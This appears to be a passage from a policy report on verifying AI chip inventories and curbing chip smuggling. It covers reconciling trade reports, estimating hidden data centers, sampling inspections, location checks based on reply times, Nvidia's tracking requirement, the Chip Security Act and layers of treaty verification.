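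The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses this method for chemicals that have both peaceful and military uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and some inks. Each year, member states tell the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) how much of each listed chemical they imported and exported, and which countries they traded with. OPCW staff compare the importers' and exporters' figures and ask governments to explain large differences. A difference counts as a discrepancy only if it exceeds 1 tonne for thiodiglycol, or 30 tonnes for common industrial chemicals such as phosgene.

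Even with these allowances, discrepancies have been routine. Member states adopted guidelines in 2008 on what counts as an import or export, and they were still discussing the mismatches at their review conference in 2013. Most of the known causes are innocent, and chips would have similar ones:

| Why the chemical reports disagree | What could happen with chips |
|---|---|
| A cargo leaves in December and arrives in January | A shipment crosses the end of a quarter |
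| The exporter names a transit port, the importer the country of origin | The seller reports the billing country, the buyer the delivery country |
| Governments set different minimum concentrations for mixtures | One side counts chips, the other servers |
| A small importer doesn't know that it has to report | A reseller falls below the threshold |

If most mismatches are clerical, officials may stop taking them seriously, and a real diversion would at first look like another late shipment. Common definitions and a serial number on every report would remove many false alarms. Reporting each sale separately would also help, because the chemical reports are national totals, in which a 20-tonne error in one shipment can cancel an opposite error in another.

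Governments already have a rough form of paired reporting in their customs records, which cover both ends of a shipment. But most international trade data use six-digit product codes that mix AI goods with others (Federal Reserve, 2026). Two countries' records could match on the value of computers shipped without showing how many contained AI chips.

Using customs data and estimates of domestic production, Epoch AI finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China made itself. According to its ownership data, Chinese companies held only a little over 5% of AI compute at the end of 2025. The gap shows how much China's share can depend on the choice of records. It isn't evidence of smuggling, because the two figures measure different things over different periods.

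Comparing paired reports can reveal a false one only if at least one side is honest. When Sophgo ordered dies from TSMC, both companies could have reported the same quantity and customer, and the dies would still have ended up in Huawei's processors.

### Estimating sites that nobody has found

Analysts can also use the overlap between two incomplete lists to estimate how many sites are missing from both. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then estimate the total from the share of a second catch that has marks.

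Suppose sales records reveal 120 AI data centers, satellite images and power data reveal 90, and 60 sites are on both lists. The sales records include 60 of the 90 sites in the second list, or two thirds. If they include the same share of all sites, the total is

120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180.

The two lists contain 150 different sites (120 + 90 − 60), so about 30 of the estimated 180 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, the 95% range for the total is roughly 160 to 200.

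The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a site more likely to be on the other. This is doubtful for data centers, because a large site both buys more chips and is easier to see from space. Suppose there are 100 large sites, each with a 90% chance of being on each list, and 100 small ones, each with a 20% chance. Each list then has about 110 sites, with 85 in common, and the formula gives 142 instead of 200. Because the same sites tend to be missing from both lists, the lists overlap more than the formula assumes, and the estimate is too low.

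Splitting the sites by size would fix this example, since the formula gives 100 for each group separately. It wouldn't help with sites that have no chance of being on one of the lists. If another 40 data centers used only smuggled chips and sat inside ordinary office buildings, the three numbers and the estimate would stay the same. Lists that share sources have a similar weakness. Epoch AI finds many of its sites through the news, so a second list compiled from press reports would mostly repeat the first.

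Matching errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. Epoch AI treats nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometres apart, while a sales record may give each building's address. If an official failed to recognise 10 of the 60 shared sites, the estimate would rise from 180 to 216. The method also counts sites, not chips. The 30 missing sites might hold a few thousand chips each or, less plausibly, a few hundred thousand.

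### The gas that contradicted the reports

Scientists have had a much better check than any of these for one banned product, CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Because it destroys the ozone layer, governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing it by 2010. Governments reported production close to zero from 2006.

CFC-11 still leaks from old foam, but the leaks should shrink each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature*, using measurements from monitoring stations around the world, that the decline in the gas's concentration had slowed by about half after 2012. Annual emissions had apparently risen by around 13,000 tonnes, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the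 north. The team concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again without reporting it.

Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) then used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes of the annual increase, at least 40% to 60% of the global rise, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The monitoring network didn't cover enough of the world to locate the rest. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11. Global emissions fell sharply in 2018 and 2019.

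The wind carried CFC-11 to stations in other countries, so the scientists could detect it without a list of factories or permission to inspect them. CFC-11 has no natural source, so every molecule had come from a factory. The scientists also had decades of measurements from before the violation, so they could see the trend change.

AI chips emit nothing comparable to CFC-11. They use electricity and give off heat, but so do steelworks and ordinary web servers. The heat fades within a short distance of the building, so an observer usually has to suspect a site before measuring it. The signal is also far weaker. The unreported CFC-11 raised global emissions of the gas by a quarter, whereas 70,000 hidden H100s would need 98 megawatts, about 0.003% of the world's electricity use.

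## Inspections, sampling and location checks

Nobody can detect AI chips from a distance the way scientists detected CFC-11, so an official checking a list of chips has to visit them or contact them over a network. Both methods work only for declared chips, because the official knows where each chip should be and can check a random sample. The official has to search for undeclared chips because they are not on the list.

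Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat verifying declared computing and ruling out undeclared computing as separate tasks. For declared computing, a verifier checks that the models and results were produced as claimed. For undeclared computing, the verifier has to account for all use of the known data centers and establish that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips.

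### How many chips to check

Suppose an inspector picks serial numbers at random from a company's list and asks to see each chip. If a fraction f of the listed chips is missing, each pick has a chance of 1 − f of landing on a chip that is there. The chance that n picks find at least one gap is

detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1% of the chips are missing, 300 checks give 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The number of checks an inspector needs depends on the share of chips that is missing and hardly at all on the length of the list. If the same share is missing, 300 checks work about as well for 8 million chips as for 8,000. For a 95% chance of detection, the inspector needs roughly three divided by the missing share, or 3,000 checks if 0.1% are missing. Finding a small diversion from a large stock therefore takes many checks. If 8,000 chips disappeared from a declared stock of 20 million, inspectors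 would need about 7,500 checks.

The chips to inspect also have to be picked independently, because smugglers often move whole servers. If 1% of the servers are gone, an inspector who saves time by picking 38 servers at random and checking all eight chips in each (304 chips) has only a 32% chance of discovering that any are missing. Visiting just a few data centers has the same drawback, since all the missing chips may come from a site that the inspectors skipped.

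The formula holds only if inspectors always notice a missing chip. If a substitute fools them half the time, the chance that 300 checks find a 1% gap is 78%. Honest companies will have gaps too. If 0.5% of chips are away for repair, 300 checks will find an average of 1.5 missing chips, and the inspector will need the repair records to explain them.

If an inspector checks 300 listed chips and finds them all, the inspector can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the listed chips are missing. The result doesn't cover chips that were never listed. In the running example, inspectors could find all 8,000 chips on the cloud provider's list and learn nothing about the 2,000 that the distributor sold to a silent buyer.

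### Sampling from the factory's records

The result changes if the official samples from the factory's records instead. The packager and Nvidia have the serial numbers of all 10,000 chips that the distributor imported. The official picks some of these numbers, asks Nvidia who bought each chip, and then asks each successive holder who has it now, until an inspector can look at the chip. This tests the chain of custody, the record of every holder from manufacture onwards. One chip in five went to the silent buyer, so a random sample of 14 serial numbers has a 96% chance of including at least one of that buyer's chips.

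This method can also find stocks that a comparison of totals would miss. The 70,000 hidden chips in the earlier material balance were too few to stand out from the errors in the estimates. But they made up 7% of production, so a random sample of 42 serial numbers would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, employees used to watch over a production run at the factory, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate. That is expensive and hard for millions of chips. With sampling, inspectors follow only a few hundred, but every holder has to keep records good enough to account for any of its chips that are selected.

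Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. They argue that such sites may be hard to detect, and that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work together, so a violator may not need a single large site. The chip supply chain, by contrast, is narrow enough to monitor.

Factory records remove only part of the limit, however. The sample still can't include chips made before the records begin, or chips from a foundry that doesn't share its records (SMIC might not). A packager could also write off working chips as scrap, so inspectors would have to sample the scrap as well. And a chip that is in the right place today can be moved tomorrow, so inspectors would have to repeat their location checks.

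### Timing a chip's reply

Repeated visits are expensive, and researchers have looked for ways to locate chips remotely. Satellite navigation is a poor choice, because its signals may not reach the inside of a data center and are easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, instead recommends measuring how long a chip takes to reply to a message. The check has three steps:

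1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the new number prevents anyone from reusing an old reply.
3. The landmark measures the time this took and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in ordinary optical fibre, and the signal has to go there and back. This gives

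maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2.

If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Johor, Malaysia, but not on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so a reply would take about 20 milliseconds. A cautious verifier would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres per millisecond, which no cable or radio link can exceed. That would raise the limit to 600 kilometres, still far short of China.

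The chip's owner can delay a reply but can't make it travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) therefore calls the round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick reply shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. A reply that takes 30 milliseconds could come from a chip in China or from one on a slow connection in Johor.

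Accuracy depends on having landmarks nearby. The same study tested a related method on rented chips. The method was accurate to 79 kilometres where landmarks were dense and to 298 kilometres where the nearest usable one was farther away. IAPS gives an accuracy range of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometres. An accuracy of 300 kilometres is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not from Singapore, so an inventory by country would still need addresses from the owners.

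Estimates of the cost of location verification vary but are small compared with the price of the chips. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports another IAPS estimate, of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. The higher figure is about the price of 400 AI chips at $30,000 each. A demonstration on Nvidia H100s used existing Google cloud servers, which suggests governments may not need to buy many new ones.

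The main security problem is the secret key stored on the chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted it could fake the chip's location. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying chips by their physical characteristics instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

### What a timed reply leaves out

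A reply to a location check shows that a particular chip was switched on within a certain distance of a landmark. A chip in a crate can't reply, so location checks offer little visibility during shipping and warehousing (Avellar 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). This gap is serious because smuggling typically happens in transit, according to Transformer. An official could notice that a chip has never replied, but only with a register of the chips that should reply. IAPS recommends combining location checks with such a register.

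The location check doesn't show who owns a chip either. If one Malaysian company sells its servers to another without moving them, the replies don't change.

A location check also doesn't show who uses the chip. Megaspeed's data centers in Malaysia could have passed every check while Alibaba rented their chips from abroad. This gap is large for estimates of China's computing power, since ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of it. It matters less for a count of the world's chips, because renting out a chip changes neither the total nor the chip's location. Officials need the cloud provider's customer records to identify a chip's user.

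### Visits, video and timed replies compared

Avellar compares three ways to check a chip's location that governments or companies could introduce within about a year.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Effective | Costly and labour-intensive | High-risk exports |
| Live or recorded video | Needs fewer staff and less travel | Easier to stage, including with AI-generated video | Follow-up when something looks wrong |
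| Timed replies | Near-real-time results at low cost | Little visibility before chips are running | Routine checks |

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, is less favourable to video. It judges timed replies and physical inspections the most feasible methods, and timed replies more robust than video, mail-in inspections or inventory software. Avellar argues for video because it costs little, which matters because BIS is short of money. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar doubts that even this would close its resource gap.

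Both reports recommend combining the methods. Using timed replies to choose which chips to inspect could greatly reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 5,000 of a million registered chips have gone to a forbidden buyer. Inspectors picking chips at random would need about 600 checks for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Now suppose every diverted chip stops replying, as do 3% of honest owners' chips because of faults or repairs. About one in seven silent chips would then be diverted, so inspectors would need only 20 checks of silent chips for the same chance. If an eighth of honest owners' chips were silent because they were in storage awaiting installation, inspectors would need about 76.

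CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for reporting that a chip has left its intended location, because a chip may change hands several times and no owner may feel responsible for reporting it. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET would have a third party certified by BIS run the servers. It warns that the method's shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention.

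### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers

Nvidia has software, Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate a chip's location. The company announced it in December 2025 as an optional product for managing data centers. It estimates location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol their chips to be official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferential access to chips. But by default the software didn't share the chips' locations with Nvidia or the US government, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026).

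Nvidia widened the requirement on 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang's first appearance before Congress that week. Neoclouds outside the United States will have to use Fleet Intelligence and provide location information for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. Nvidia will also inspect equipment after it reaches customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalties for companies that don't comply.

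The software covered more than 100,000 chips at the time. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, so the software covered less than 1.5% of even that older total. Coverage will grow as more neoclouds install the software, but the requirement, as announced, doesn't apply to American companies or to distributors. In the alleged Supermicro scheme, most of the servers passed through brokers, who may never have switched them on.

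Under the requirement, Nvidia also checks its own customers using its own servers, the kind of conflict of interest CSET wants to avoid. Outsiders don't yet know what BIS will receive in an audit or how often it will ask.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon make location checks compulsory for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

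The committee's text gives the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Commerce chooses which mechanisms qualify, and they can be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Commerce must also require reports to BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't gone to a forbidden destination, after allowing reasonable time for repairs, so a mechanism that stops responding without explanation would have to be reported.

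In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, objects to the word "periodic". She argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, because a holder could otherwise move equipment before the inspectors arrive. The objection is sound, though Commerce could still require random visits in its rules. She also criticises the deadlines. The original bill allowed 180 days for the basic mechanisms, and stronger ones might now become compulsory only about four years after enactment.

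The most useful provision for an inventory is probably the one that would let the Commerce Department record where each advanced chip sent abroad is and who uses it. Keeping this record would be optional, but Rehman wants to make it compulsory. Even a complete record would leave out chips that never left the United States, where most AI compute has gone.

The bill was close to passing in early December 2026 but wasn't yet law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill. Scott was the last congressional leader whose approval the bill needed. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century. If the committee's deadline survives and the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce will have until December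 2027 to require the first mechanisms.

The Act would help to locate chips but not to switch them off. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate. Location checks based on timed replies leave enforcement to exporters, regulators and inspectors, so *5G CATS* (2026) proposes an additional chip that could act against a device outside its authorised region.

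### Objections to tracking chips

Opponents argue that tracking makes chips less secure. Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, warns that hackers would attack the tracking system and that it could expose sensitive sites. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether such features could give Americans a back door, which the company denies. Supporters respond that checking a chip's location by timing its reply doesn't require a remote off-switch. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring mechanisms "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The clause addresses the fear of an off-switch, but a database of chip locations would still interest spies, whoever kept it.

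Location checks also raise privacy concerns, because a cloud provider may not want a rival or a foreign government to know where its machines are. IAPS replies that the method lets owners prove an approximate location but doesn't let anyone monitor them against their will. CAIS Action Fund points out that a military or other sensitive site that keeps its machines offline could choose audits instead. But an inspector inside the building could learn more than a landmark server would reveal, so some owners may find audits more intrusive.

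Buyers who dislike tracking could also turn to Huawei. Transformer notes that Huawei's chips remain far behind American ones in quality and scale, so few buyers would switch for this reason alone now. If they did, an inventory based on American records would become less complete, because Huawei doesn't report to BIS. A treaty that also covered Chinese chip makers would remove this incentive to switch.

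Hoefer's objection about cost is harder to dismiss. Honest companies would have to install the software and explain false alarms, while smugglers who already hide behind shell companies might carry on much as before. Avellar answers that a check needn't be impossible to evade, as long as it makes evasion more expensive. CSET likewise expects location checks to generate leads for investigators and impose costs on smugglers. The strength of this reply depends on whether BIS investigates the real alarms, because false ones cost honest companies money either way.

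The industry has also questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, though they never put it in writing and Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account. Nvidia's decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad weakens the claim that tracking can't work, but 100,000 chips is a small trial for a system that would have to cover millions.

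### Paying people to report smuggling

An employee who has seen servers leave a warehouse can report chips that no inspector has on a list. In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay people for such information. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the main terms:

- Informants whose original information leads to successful enforcement could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.
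- BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure platform for tips, and 60 days to open a formal investigation of a credible one.
- Employers could not dismiss or harass employees who lawfully report violations.

The bill then went to the House.

A $1 billion fine, which Reuters reported TSMC might face over the Sophgo dies, would bring an informant a reward of between $100 million and $300 million. But the reward depends on what the government collects, and a shell company that closes after one shipment may pay nothing. The best-informed people may also work in Malaysia or China, where an American law against firing informants would be hard to enforce. The programme is therefore likely to work best against large companies with assets in the United States, such as server makers and cloud providers.

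### Layers of checks for a treaty

A treaty would face a harder problem than export controls, because a government might help hide the chips. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one doesn't defeat the whole system.

| Layer | Evidence it provides | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Some versions are common, but serious security problems remain |
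| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Possible to add to existing chips, but needs more development |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Whether declared work accounts for the computing done | Possible to add, but needs trusted computers to check the results |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports of any kind of violation | Nearly ready |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistencies between accounts | Nearly ready |
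| National intelligence | Information from agents, intercepted messages and computer systems | Already in use, but hard for other countries to check |

The first three layers could give detailed evidence about how known chips are used. But a network tap can record only the machines connected to it, so a verifier also has to establish that no others exist. Scher and Thiergart would start with physical inspections, which could begin immediately if governments allowed access, and develop secure hardware in the meantime. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version of a monitoring device for existing chips in less than two years. Avellar suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for methods a later treaty might use.

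The other three layers are better suited to finding hidden data centers. If each independently had a 30% chance of revealing one within a year, together they would have a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³). However, whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same staff, so a government that chose or threatened its employees carefully could weaken both layers, which would make the combined chance lower than 66%.

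Inspectors still have to follow up a tip with a visit. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a government that accuses another and finds nothing suffers politically.

In 1993 nuclear inspectors from the IAEA asked to visit two undeclared sites in North Korea, after the agency's measurements contradicted the country's declaration and American satellite images raised further suspicions. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker and colleagues suggest that an AI agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Other governments could then respond without waiting for inspectors to prove that a building contained chips, but they would still have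 to agree on what to do.
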